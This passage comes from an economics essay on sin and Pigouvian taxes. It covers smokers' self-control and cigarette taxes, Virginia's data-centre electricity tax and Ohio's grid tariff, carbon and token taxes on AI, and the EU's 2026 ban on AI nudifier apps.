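The evidence on quitting is easier to explain away. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. The average smoker tried once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week. A perfectly consistent person might wish to be a non-smoker but find quitting too hard to be worth it, or might keep trying in the hope of finding a week when it is easy. Gruber and Köszegi admit this, but doubt that smokers would need so many attempts to learn how hard quitting is. That seems right, though smokers who want to quit may not want to pay more for cigarettes.

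Gruber and Mullainathan (2005) came closest to directly testing whether cigarette taxes make smokers better off. They compared changes in those taxes with how happy likely smokers said they were. Haavio and Kotakorpi cite the study as evidence that sin taxes can benefit the people who pay them. Such evidence is less useful for answering Mill, who would have objected to an unwanted tax even if the smoker later felt better for it.

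Voting looks like a better test of consent, and Haavio and Kotakorpi modeled how people with self-control problems would vote. In their model, voters know their own weakness and choose a tax that starts in the next period. The delay is essential because nobody would vote for a tax that applied only to the present. Suppose first that each person gets back exactly what they pay, as a lump sum that does not depend on their choices. Each voter then wants the rate that corrects their own mistake. Someone who would overlook 40 cents of harm votes for a 40-cent tax, and someone who would overlook none votes for no tax. A user who votes this way is choosing to be restrained, so the objection that the tax is paternalistic is much weaker.

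In practice, governments do not refund each smoker the tax they paid. When everybody gets an equal refund, light users and abstainers gain from what heavy users pay, which gives them a financial reason to vote for the tax, unrelated to anyone's self-control. Haavio and Kotakorpi note that only 20 to 30 per cent of people smoked in most EU countries. The deciding voter is therefore a non-smoker, who gains most from the rate that raises the most revenue. Mill set the same rate as the upper limit, though for different reasons.

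In the model, such a majority usually taxes smokers too lightly rather than too heavily. If a product is so harmful that nobody would use it after proper reflection, the best tax is high enough to end its use, but that tax would raise no revenue for the majority to share. Either way, a popular vote for a cigarette tax is very weak evidence of whether smokers consent to it.

*Time-Inconsistency and Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, 2004) proposes a voluntary smoking licence. Smokers would pay a fee early on to have the government tax their cigarettes later, rather than to be exempt from a tax, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's scheme. The government would also promise them a fixed sum in the later period, set in advance to match the tax they were likely to pay. Each cigarette would then cost more, but the smoker's later budget would be no smaller. Smokers with no self-control problem would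 decline the licence and pay nothing, which avoids the unfairness of charging them for other people's mistakes. The main difficulty is enforcement. Licence-holders would have an incentive to keep the fixed sum and get a friend to buy their cigarettes, so shops would need to check everyone's identity card.

Some smokers would not buy the licence because they do not know they need it. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of the ones who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of the ones who expected to carry on. Mill's principle applies only to adults, but they may misjudge themselves in the same way. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla accept that such people would turn the licence down, and that taxing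 them anyway is paternalism. Gruber and Köszegi did not calculate a tax for people who underestimate their self-control problem, but they argue that it would be higher than for smokers who recognise theirs, and much higher if the misjudgement is serious. The commitment defence is therefore weakest for the people with the most to gain from the tax, since they would have to be persuaded afterwards that it had been a good idea.

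### Whitman's argument from Coase

Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, attacks the comparison with pollution. He accepts for the sake of argument that a person consists of a present self, who enjoys the cigarette, and a future self, who gets the illness. But he points out that economists who treat the illness as a kind of pollution use Pigou's theory as it stood before Coase criticised it in 1960.

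Coase argued that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other. Aircraft noise harms people who live near an airport, but restricting flights harms the airport and its passengers. The sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm, whoever seems to have caused it. Whitman applies the same reasoning to a smoker's present and future selves. Smoking harms the future self, but flushing the cigarettes down the toilet harms the present one. The conflict alone does not show which self should give way, and Whitman observes that misers and workaholics seem to have the opposite problem of sacrificing too much for their future selves.

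Many people would choose $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Whitman adds that a planner could make their choices consistent either by making them always wait for the larger sum or by making them always take the smaller one. Economists who favour sin taxes choose the patient option, and he thinks they have no grounds for doing so.

He is right that conflict alone does not settle the question. But Gruber and Köszegi's long-run standard counts the present self's pleasure from each cigarette in full, and leaves out only the extra weight that the pleasure gets from being immediate. Haavio and Kotakorpi justify leaving that out on the grounds that a person takes the long-run view of every period except the current one, and that no single period should count for much in a long life made up of short periods. Suppose someone will smoke a cigarette next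 Friday. On Monday they may hope not to smoke it, and years later, when the damage appears, they will wish they hadn't. The cigarette seems worthwhile to them only on Friday. That does not prove their judgement on Friday wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to their judgement on the other days.

Whitman's second argument is that people can bargain with themselves, as Coase's neighbours can with each other. Some people never allow themselves a cigarette because they know that one will lead to another. Others smoke only in company, which limits the habit but lets them enjoy it without guilt. People may also buy themselves a treat for abstaining. A tax that ignores these bargains can do harm. In Whitman's example, a snack cake is worth $5 to the present self and does $4 of harm to the future self, so it is worth eating. A tax of $1.50 cuts the present self's net benefit to $3.50. The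 future self can now offer a reward of, say, $3.75 for not eating the cake, and the present self will accept, so the person gives up a cake worth $1 more than the harm it does.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to someone who has no internality left. A person whose private rules already account for all $4 of damage is like a self-controlled smoker, and everyone agrees that a tax makes such people worse off. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many smokers have rules that work. Whitman concedes that the case for a tax is stronger when people cannot keep their bargains with themselves, provided they do not borrow to pay the tax and leave the debt to their future selves.

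Gruber and Köszegi doubt that private bargains would bind smokers well enough. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a reason to sell the antidote. A contract with a penalty for smoking would be hard to enforce, because smoking is difficult to prove in court. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* likewise assumes that smokers cannot commit themselves, and notes that those who foresaw temptation would not need a tax if they could restrict their own future access to cigarettes. Whitman treats resolutions and self-imposed penalties as signs that people are solving the problem. But over half of serious attempts to quit fail within a week, so people have probably not solved most of it.

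His argument weakens the case for a tax of this size more than the case for having one at all. He points out that laboratory choices between sums of money do not capture the personal rules people live by, so they may exaggerate how impatiently people behave in daily life. This casts doubt on the 90 per cent figure in the cigarette estimate, which comes from that kind of research. The model allows for some self-restraint, which is why it gives $1.70 instead of $3.05, but it does not allow for every rule a smoker might adopt. The objection applies less to the soda estimate, because Allcott and colleagues started from what households actually bought, which already reflects any personal rules they followed.

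Coase's work also suggests asking who can avoid the harm most easily. Whitman imagines a future self who takes up exercise or heart medicine so that the present self can go on eating. That might be a reasonable arrangement for a few snacks, but it looks like a poor one when six years of life are at stake, since a smoker's future self can best limit the harm by quitting. Whitman's last objection is that one rate cannot suit everybody and that officials lack the knowledge and incentives to choose it well. This applies to every sin tax and is a reason to keep the rate low.

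### Which self should count

Gruber and Köszegi judge the tax by the preferences a person has before temptation arrives. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, finds this standard attractive for smoking, where a decision made a year ahead is probably better than one made with a cigarette in hand. But the earlier decision can also be the foolish one. Someone might commit himself to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year just to boast about it at tonight's party, and once on the mountain he would have good reason to resent that decision.

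Plain mistakes are at the other extreme. Rasmusen quotes an example from the economists Bernheim and Rangel about American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. Pulling them back doesn't override anything they value. Mill similarly thought that anyone may seize a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Mill would not have extended this to someone who knows the danger and crosses anyway. A smoker who misjudges how hard it will be to quit is somewhat like the visitors to London, unlike a smoker who knows the odds and smokes anyway.

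Rasmusen looked for a test that does not favour any one self. He borrowed the standard test for policies that help some people and hurt others, which a policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if no money changes hands. In his model a person lives for three periods. Smoking in the middle period gives one unit of pleasure and causes more than one unit of harm in the last. The person can save but cannot borrow.

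The tests set different thresholds for how much harm is too much. Suppose, for illustration, that smoking gives one unit of pleasure and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Ordinary impatience makes each period count for 80 per cent as much as the one before, and present bias cuts everything after the current period by another 10 per cent. The middle self therefore counts 72 per cent of the harm, and smokes if the harm is less than about 1.39. The first self would allow smoking only if the harm is less than 1.25. Under the compensation test, the last self could pay the middle one enough to abstain whenever the harm is more than 1.05, which is the unit of pleasure plus interest.

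| Later harm from one unit of pleasure | What the smoker does | The first self would prefer | The compensation test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Smokes | Smoking | Smoking |
| 1.15 | Smokes | Smoking | A ban |
| 1.30 | Smokes | A ban | A ban |
| 1.45 | Abstains | Abstaining | Abstaining |

The second row does not depend on present bias. Without that bias, the smoker would still smoke at a harm of 1.15, and the compensation test would still support a ban, even though his decision would be consistent and no earlier self would object to it. Once later selves count as separate people with claims of their own, the harm a smoker does to himself becomes very like harm to a bystander, and Mill's distinction between the two disappears. But the same reasoning also leaves ordinary impatience open to regulation. Rasmusen notes that it weakens the usual argument against laws that restrict lending,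 because a borrower spends money that a later self must repay.

This argument is not a good defence of sin taxes because it would also justify the state in correcting every choice that favours the present, which most supporters of a tobacco tax do not want. A later self also differs from a bystander because it was once the person who chose, and it has the memory of the pleasure as well as the damage. It seems better to treat the two selves as a way of describing a conflict within one person than as two people with rights against each other.

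The compensation test also has a technical weakness, because it supports a ban only when the person would want money moved from later life to the present. Someone who is already saving has chosen to set money aside for later, and would not want it back as a reward for abstaining. The test therefore doesn't support a ban for a saver without present bias, even though smoking is just as harmful, but it still can for a saver with present bias, over a narrower range of harm. Rasmusen thinks the test may offer a reason to regulate the vices of the young and the poor in particular, since they find it hardest to borrow. But he also doubts a test that gives different results for people with and without savings, and he ends by recommending a simpler test that compares what the present and later selves would each pay an outsider to get their way.

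Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla would accept only policies that leave every self (the smoker at each point in life) at least as well off, and they argue that a tax alone fails this test. A young smoker may gain from the tax, but a smoker near the end of life has little future left to protect and just pays more. Gruber and Köszegi argue that a small tax passes, because they assume that the smoker lives a very long time and gets the revenue back in every period. Each self then loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, and gains from the other selves smoking less too. In both analyses, whether the tax leaves the older smoker worse off depends heavily on getting the money back.

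The choice of which self's preferences to follow usually has little effect on the tax rate. Gruber and Köszegi considered following the smoker's preferences on the day the tax takes effect, when the smoker wants to limit all later smoking but not that day's. This gives a lower tax than the long-run standard, but they report that the difference is small unless present bias is severe or people care little about the future in general. By contrast, changing the assumed weight on the future from 90 to 95 per cent halves the tax.

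## Data centres and AI tokens: charges for costs that fall on others

A tax on data centres mostly avoids the argument over paternalism, because the people who breathe a power station's fumes did not choose the AI work it powers. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024, and roughly 70 per cent of Americans oppose having one built near them, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). People complain about dirty air, overloaded power lines and higher bills, but not all of these complaints justify a Pigouvian charge.

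### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and in July 2026 it became the first American state to tax the electricity they use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour, whether they buy the power or generate it themselves. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services are exempt. The first payments were due in September 2026, and the tax expires on 1 July 2028.

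The electricity tax was a compromise in a budget dispute. Since 2010 Virginia has let data centres buy qualifying equipment free of sales tax, which will cost the state about $1.3 billion in the new tax's first year. *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the state senate wanted to repeal this exemption, but the House of Delegates and the governor, Abigail Spanberger, refused to do so without a study. Spanberger said the new tax would make the industry pay "its fair share" and stop it driving up costs for families. These aims concern who should fund the government and how much families pay in bills, not pollution.

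Even so, TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the tax Pigouvian, on the grounds that electricity is a reasonable proxy for the harm. It also offers some support for keeping the exemption. A sales tax on servers discourages investment whether or not the servers harm anyone, while a charge on electricity at least falls on something connected with the harm.

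The design is less Pigouvian than the base, because the state keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators reach that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and the legislature expects to collect the full amount. If they used 60 billion, they would pay $660 million and get about $60 million back, so the effective rate would be 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At 100 billion it would be 0.6 cents. A single operator would still pay something for using more, because its share of the total would rise, but the industry as a whole would pay no more tax as it grew. A charge for harm to others would have no such cap, because the pollution from each kilowatt-hour does not fall as total use rises.

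### What the pollution costs

The legislature did not derive 1.1 cents from an estimate of harm, but the rate could still be roughly right. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) provides a way to check. Muller estimated the emissions of about 2,800 data centres from their power use and the average mix of power stations in each grid region. He then modelled how fine particles spread from county to county and how many early deaths they cause. He valued each death at about $10 million and each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190.

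The damage from about 250 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025 was $24.6 billion, four-fifths of it from greenhouse gases. The national average was therefore about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which can be compared with Virginia's rate. The table also includes a tax that Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed in 2024 to curb carbon emissions and air pollution from AI, as described in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

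| Basis of the charge | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Virginia's tax | 1.1 |
| Muller's estimate, local air pollution only | 2.0 |
| Muller's estimate, all pollution, carbon at $50 a ton | 4.0 |
| Hebous and Vernon-Lin's proposal | 5.2 |
| Muller's estimate, all pollution, carbon at $190 a ton | 9.8 |

Virginia's rate is low by any of these measures. It adds about 12 per cent to the average commercial price of power in the state, while in six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per unit of electricity exceeds the whole commercial price. A much higher charge would still leave most AI work worth doing. Muller provisionally calculates that if AI adds half a per cent to American output, the pollution cancels only 2.4 per cent of that gain.

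These averages are an imperfect guide to the right rate, because a Pigouvian charge should equal the marginal harm. When a new data centre starts up, the extra power may come from a gas plant that would otherwise be idle, while the region's nuclear plants run as before. The marginal harm would then be higher than the average. If the operator pays for a new wind farm, the marginal harm could be much lower.

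Virginia's tax does not reflect such differences. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* points out that operators pay the same rate on both. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns against the tax break, commissioned an analysis of one data centre in northern Virginia with its own gas turbines and diesel generators. The council's *It's Time to End Data Centers' Massive Tax Break* puts the possible damage to health at $53 million to $99 million a year. That operator's tax bill would not fall if it replaced the turbines with solar panels and batteries. Bornstein and Bedi object to Hebous and Vernon-Lin's proposal for the same reason. A tax on emissions would avoid this flaw. At 1.1 cents the flaw does limited damage, since the rate is well below the harm from a typical unit of fossil-fuelled power, but it would matter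 more at 5 or 10 cents.

Operators might also move to another state. Whether that defeats the tax's purpose depends on the pollutant. Moving a data centre's diesel generators from a suburb to an empty plain reduces the harm to people's lungs, which is part of what the tax is for. But the move doesn't help the climate unless the new site uses cleaner power.

### Ohio's tariff and the cost of the grid

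Data centres also need substations, power lines and generating capacity, which utilities have to build before they know how much electricity a new customer will use. If the customer uses less than expected, the utility still has to pay for what it built. With the regulator's approval, it may recover the money from other customers, including households whose use has not changed.

Ohio's utility regulator dealt with this through a tariff, meaning the terms on which a utility sells power. As Faivre and Cen explain, large data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they have contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a company reserves 100 megawatts and needs only 40. It pays for 85, so other customers are exposed to the cost of 15 unused megawatts instead of 60. The tariff gives developers a reason not to reserve capacity they may never need,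 though critics say the protection has flaws.

The tariff goes to the utility rather than the government, so it is not a levy. This is an advantage because the company that caused the cost pays the company that incurred it, and the regulator can find the amount in the utility's accounts, whereas no such accounts exist for the damage from a ton of carbon. Virginia's tax would do little about this problem, because the company in the example would pay tax on the 40 megawatts it used and nothing on the 60 it left idle. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on reserved capacity could encourage steadier demand. Such a tax would be closer to Ohio's approach.

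It is unclear how much of the cost of data centres other people have already borne. Virginia's legislative auditors found that current electricity rates charge customers, including data centres, for the costs they cause. *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, cites this finding against the claim that households have been subsidising the industry. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, Kury (2026) is more worried about the future. He argues that nobody has settled how to calculate the cost of serving data centres, and that the full effect on prices may take years to appear.

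The rules for sharing costs do affect what households pay. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models a grid that divides the cost of its transmission lines according to each customer's demand at peak times. Data-centre growth adds 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to households' costs if data centres count towards the peak, and 1.87 cents if they do not. The 0.23-cent difference is purely a shift of cost from data centres to households, since the grid builds the same lines and wholesale prices are the same in both cases. This matters in Texas, which has divided transmission costs by demand at four peak moments and must review that method under a 2025 law.

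### Why a higher price is not in itself a harm

Even with fair rules, households' costs rise in that model, more because of the higher wholesale price of electricity than because of the new lines. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that existing data centres have raised American wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average, and by much more near the biggest clusters. Economists do not count this price rise as a reason for a Pigouvian charge, though to a family with a larger bill it looks like a cost that somebody else has imposed.

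If new data centres push the price of power from 10 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month pays $16 more, and the companies that generate the power receive $16 more. Economists call this effect a *pecuniary externality*, meaning one that works only through prices. They distinguish it from harms like smoke, because nobody gains what a person with damaged lungs has lost.

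The higher price can also move electricity to a more valuable use. The household may stop using a kilowatt-hour that it valued at 11 cents, and a data centre may use it for work worth 15, which leaves them 4 cents better off together. A 5-cent tax to offset the price rise would bring the data centre's cost to 17 cents and prevent the exchange. Investors can also use high prices to decide where to build power stations. The blog Streetwise Professor makes this point about PJM, the grid operator whose region includes much of the largest data-centre growth, where high prices at auctions for generating capacity indicate that capacity is scarce.

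An exception arises when people cannot adjust to the price. In the model in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills* (Lee and Schmalz, 2026), a household that can borrow freely gets through a period of high bills without lasting harm, because it later shares in the utilities' revenue. A household at its borrowing limit has to cut its other spending. When many households do this, house prices fall, so they can borrow even less against their homes and have to cut spending again. The cost of moving keeps them from leaving. No one in the market takes these effects into account, and people as a group end up worse off.

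Lee and Schmalz show that the problem disappears in their model if households get enough of the utilities' extra revenue while bills are high, and that a tax on household borrowing before the data centres arrive would also help, because people would then have more cash in hand. They do not conclude that the state should tax each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses. The exception is therefore an argument for getting money to families who are short of cash, and Virginia's tax does that only if the state chooses to spend the revenue that way.

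The distinction between prices and harms is clearest in a free market, but electricity is often sold by regulated utilities, whose regulators divide the costs among customers. Suppose a data centre needs a new line costing $100 million, and the regulator spreads the cost over all customers in proportion to use. If the data centre uses a fifth of the power, it pays $20 million and other customers pay $80 million. The company will ask for the line even if it is worth only $30 million to it, and building it will use up $100 million of labour and materials. That is real waste, unlike the household's $16, but both appear on the bill as a higher price.

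Pooling can also benefit households, because a large new customer helps pay a utility's fixed costs, such as the cost of its existing lines. Watten and colleagues estimate that between 2015 and 2024, a 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 per cent, though they warn that supply shortages could reverse this. Lee and Schmalz think the data largely contradict the idea that data centres lower bills. Watten and colleagues' result is at least compatible with the rise in wholesale prices, because wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

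A household's bill is therefore a poor test of whether a data centre is harming that household. The bill can fall while the air gets dirtier, or rise when the data centre is paying all of its own costs. Faivre and Cen count rising utility prices among AI's externalities because residents bear them and AI companies do not. That reasoning holds for the $80 million that other customers pay towards the new line, but not for price rises that only reflect scarcity. Shared grid costs resemble the health-insurance costs of soda drinkers, because the burden on others depends on the rules for sharing costs. Changing those rules, as Ohio did, is a more direct remedy than a tax.

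### A carbon tax for AI alone

Carbon emissions are a real harm to others, and a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so they avoid both complications. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI. Jiang argues that carbon is among the easiest of AI's harms to measure and that a well-designed tax would not deter AI development.

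The charge per query would be small. According to Bornstein and Bedi, an ordinary chatbot query takes up to 0.34 watt-hours, and American power stations emit about 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At $190 a ton, the charge would be about 2.4 cents per thousand queries. Few people would use chatbots less because of that, but a large operator might still choose cleaner power, because it would pay the charge on billions of queries.

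But if a ton of emissions does the same damage wherever it comes from, it is hard to see why only AI companies should pay for theirs. If they alone faced a charge of $190 per ton, a data centre would spend $150 to avoid a ton while a cement works passed up a chance to avoid one for $10. Charging both the same would cut more carbon for the same money. *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, from the economics newsletter energyprof, accordingly treats AI's electricity demand as a reason to price carbon throughout the economy.

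The best case for singling out AI is political. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* accepts that data centres' emissions are not particularly large compared with those of agriculture or industry. But voters dislike carbon pricing because they do not want to pay more, and they also dislike data centres, so a tax on data centres alone might pass. The newsletter suggests penalties for American companies that use data centres in countries without a carbon price, so that the tax would not drive the work abroad.

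That is a reasonable second-best argument, since pricing some emissions may be better than pricing none. But the gain could be smaller than it looks, because a data centre could avoid the tax by contracting for the output of an existing wind farm, leaving the farm's former customers to buy power from a gas plant. The operator's recorded emissions would fall without reducing total emissions. To prevent this, the tax would have to credit only clean power that would not otherwise exist, which is difficult to prove. Faivre and Cen also warn against charging twice for harm that an existing green tax already covers.

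### A tax on tokens

Other proposals would tax what AI systems produce. A token is the unit of text that an AI model processes, usually a word or part of one, and many companies charge for their models by the token. The economists Korinek and Lockwood are the best-known advocates of considering a token tax. Their argument, in *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), is largely about revenue. About three-quarters of federal revenue in the United States comes from taxes on labour, so if companies replace workers with AI, the government could lose much of its income while the economy grows. Taxing tokens sold to users would recover some of the lost revenue.

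Korinek and Lockwood think some reforms make sense now, as AI begins to displace workers, while others would do more harm than good until AI systems are far more autonomous. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, notes that Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish a tax on the final users of AI services from a tax on computing. Someone who generates a video for fun is a final user, while an engineering firm that checks a bridge design with AI is using it as an input, like steel or electricity.

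Economists usually object to taxing inputs. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht calls a tax on computing about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Suppose a firm can check a design for $8 with AI or for $10 by other means. A $3 tax on the AI method raises its price to $11, so the firm switches to the other method. The switch wastes $2, and the tax raises no revenue. But if the AI method did $3 of damage to other people, switching would save $1 overall. The Pigouvian case for taxing an input depends entirely on damage to others.

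Politicians have mostly presented the token tax as a source of money. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief describes a plan by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, for a "modest fee" on companies' AI use of a fraction of a cent per token. An ordinary query involves about 750 tokens in the question and answer together, so even a hundredth of a cent per token would add 7.5 cents to it. That is about 3,000 times the carbon charge calculated above. Carbon alone would justify about 3 cents per million tokens. Anyone who wants a substantial token tax therefore has to justify it by another harm or as a way of raising revenue.

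### Equal use, unequal harm

AI also harms bystanders in other ways, but the number of tokens is a very poor measure of that harm. The law professor Victor Fleischer, in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, argues that a Pigouvian tax works well only if each unit of the activity does about the same harm, or if the government can easily see the differences and charge accordingly. Carbon meets the first condition, and traffic meets the second because a city can charge more for driving downtown at rush hour. Where harm varies widely and the government cannot observe it, he thinks a Pigouvian tax may do little good.

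Tokens fail both tests. Two people might each buy 10 million tokens a month. One translates manuals for small companies, earning $600 a month after costs and harming nobody. The other earns $1,500 by sending out thousands of junk job applications, which take the recipients $2,000 worth of time to sort through. Ideally, only the spammer would stop.

The average harm is $1,000 per person, or $100 per million tokens. A tax at that rate charges each of them $1,000 a month. The translator stops, while the spammer pays and continues. The spammer would stop only at a rate above $150, and the translator can afford at most $60, so no single rate stops the spammer without also stopping the translator. The tax at the average rate is worse than no tax, because it destroys $600 of useful work and prevents no harm. The average in the joint formula gives most weight to the people who respond most to price,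 and here those are the harmless ones.

A higher rate for harmful uses would solve the problem only if someone could identify those uses, and an AI company that could tell junk applications from translation could refuse to write the junk applications instead.

Electricity use tracks harm less closely than carbon emissions do, but more closely than token counts. The harm per kilowatt-hour varies with the fuel, the place and the time of day, but power companies already record all three. Virginia could charge more for power from a diesel generator in a suburb than for power from a solar farm without investigating what anyone used it for.

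Tokens are also hard to count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, asks how a tax authority would identify a single token. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a company could lower its tax by using longer tokens. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens sold to users would largely miss the training of new models and could encourage firms to build their own systems instead of buying them.

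### Taxes that rest on neither harm

In their survey, Faivre and Cen give three purposes for AI taxes: correcting harm, sharing AI's costs and gains more fairly, and paying for regulators. They think the corrective case for a tax is stronger the closer the tax is to the harmful activity, and that taxes on profits or revenue are better suited to the other two purposes. They do not recommend one design, and they accept that some harms are too uncertain to price well and that others perhaps should not have a price.

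*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, shows how far the debate has spread beyond harm. Ramzanali sorts the options by what they would tax and declines to recommend a single approach.

| Category | Number of taxes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Electricity tax, emissions tax, water fee, property tax |
| Chips | 2 | Computer equipment tax, AI chip tariff |
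| Data | 3 | Data broker tax, surveillance data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | Token tax, windfall profits tax, public ownership |
| Automation | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

Only the electricity tax, the emissions tax and the water fee are based directly on physical resource use or pollution. A few others, such as a tax on surveillance data, might loosely track a harm. Most of the rest, including the wealth tax and the tax on windfall profits, would fall on people and companies because they have money, whether or not they have hurt anyone. None of the 34 is named for a harm that users do to themselves. Ramzanali's stated aims include getting companies to pay their fair share and checking concentrations of power. Those may be good aims, but no one can calculate a Pigouvian or sin tax rate from them.

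The taxes on automation are harder to classify. A worker who loses a job to AI suffers a serious loss, but much of it comes through the market, like the household's higher electricity bill, and the employer and its customers gain from the cheaper work. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not an externality in itself and look instead for wider effects, such as the payroll tax that the government no longer collects. They also cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that laid-off workers buy less from other businesses, a loss that the firm that dismissed them has no reason to consider. If that effect is large, a tax on automation would have a Pigouvian basis, though its rate should match the lost demand, not the lost wages.

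Lawmakers do not always say which purpose they have in mind. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people began choosing a tax before anyone had settled what it was for. They were responding to Senator Ron Wyden, who in August 2026 proposed limiting tax breaks for new data centres and adding an excise tax to help the communities and workers most affected. Such a tax could be a charge for harm if its rate reflected how much data centres harm their neighbours, but it would be redistribution if Congress set the rate by how much help it wanted to fund.

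The purpose of a charge also affects which outcomes a government wants. In Virginia, revenue from the electricity tax is helping to lower health-insurance rates for 200,000 people. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. If operators did the same work with half the electricity, a Pigouvian charge would have achieved its purpose, but the state would have to replace the lost insurance funding.

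## Sexual deepfakes: whether deliberate misuse should be taxed or banned

A student who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate harms someone else, as a polluting factory does. A tax on harm to others could reduce this harm, but it would still allow anyone willing to pay to make the pictures. The European Union has instead banned AI tools that make them, often called "nudification" apps or nudifiers, since 2 December 2026.

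### What the European Union banned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or pictures of invented adults. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, who fears that having to show that a person is identifiable will make it harder for victims to get protection.

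A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. The provider of a general image generator also breaks it if prohibited output is foreseeable and repeatable and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters on requests and results. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model becomes responsible for the altered version, according to Koever (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

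The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system to make prohibited material, but the definition of "deployer" given with the EU AI Act's *Article 5* excludes personal, non-professional use. The student is therefore probably outside the ban, though Euronews (2026) describes the ban as applying to users too. National criminal law may still apply to the student.

Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

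Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU's ban, according to Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth, which operates under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Austria's Green party complained that the country had not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but site operators face no penalty under a ban until someone enforces it.

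### Who the victims are

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of those members, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

The figure of 50 counts members linked to this trade, often indirectly, and the number with fake images of themselves could be much lower. Eight members, all women, appeared in sexualised images that were still online. Twenty-two appeared on pages that showed a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier. Many other results were search-engine entries for material that may have disappeared or never existed. The Greens/EFA campaign page *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* gives a broader count of 147 politicians across Europe, 138 of them women.

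The total number of victims is unknown because, although politicians are easy to search for by name, nobody has a similar list of schoolchildren or office workers. Euronews cites an estimate of 8 million deepfakes online in 2025, but that includes non-sexual ones. The harm per image is just as uncertain, since a picture may never leave its maker's phone or may spread through a whole school.

### A price permits and a sanction forbids

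Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something the law allows, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A parking meter charges a price, while a fine for blocking a fire station is a sanction. The driver who pays the meter has done nothing wrong, even if the two amounts are the same.

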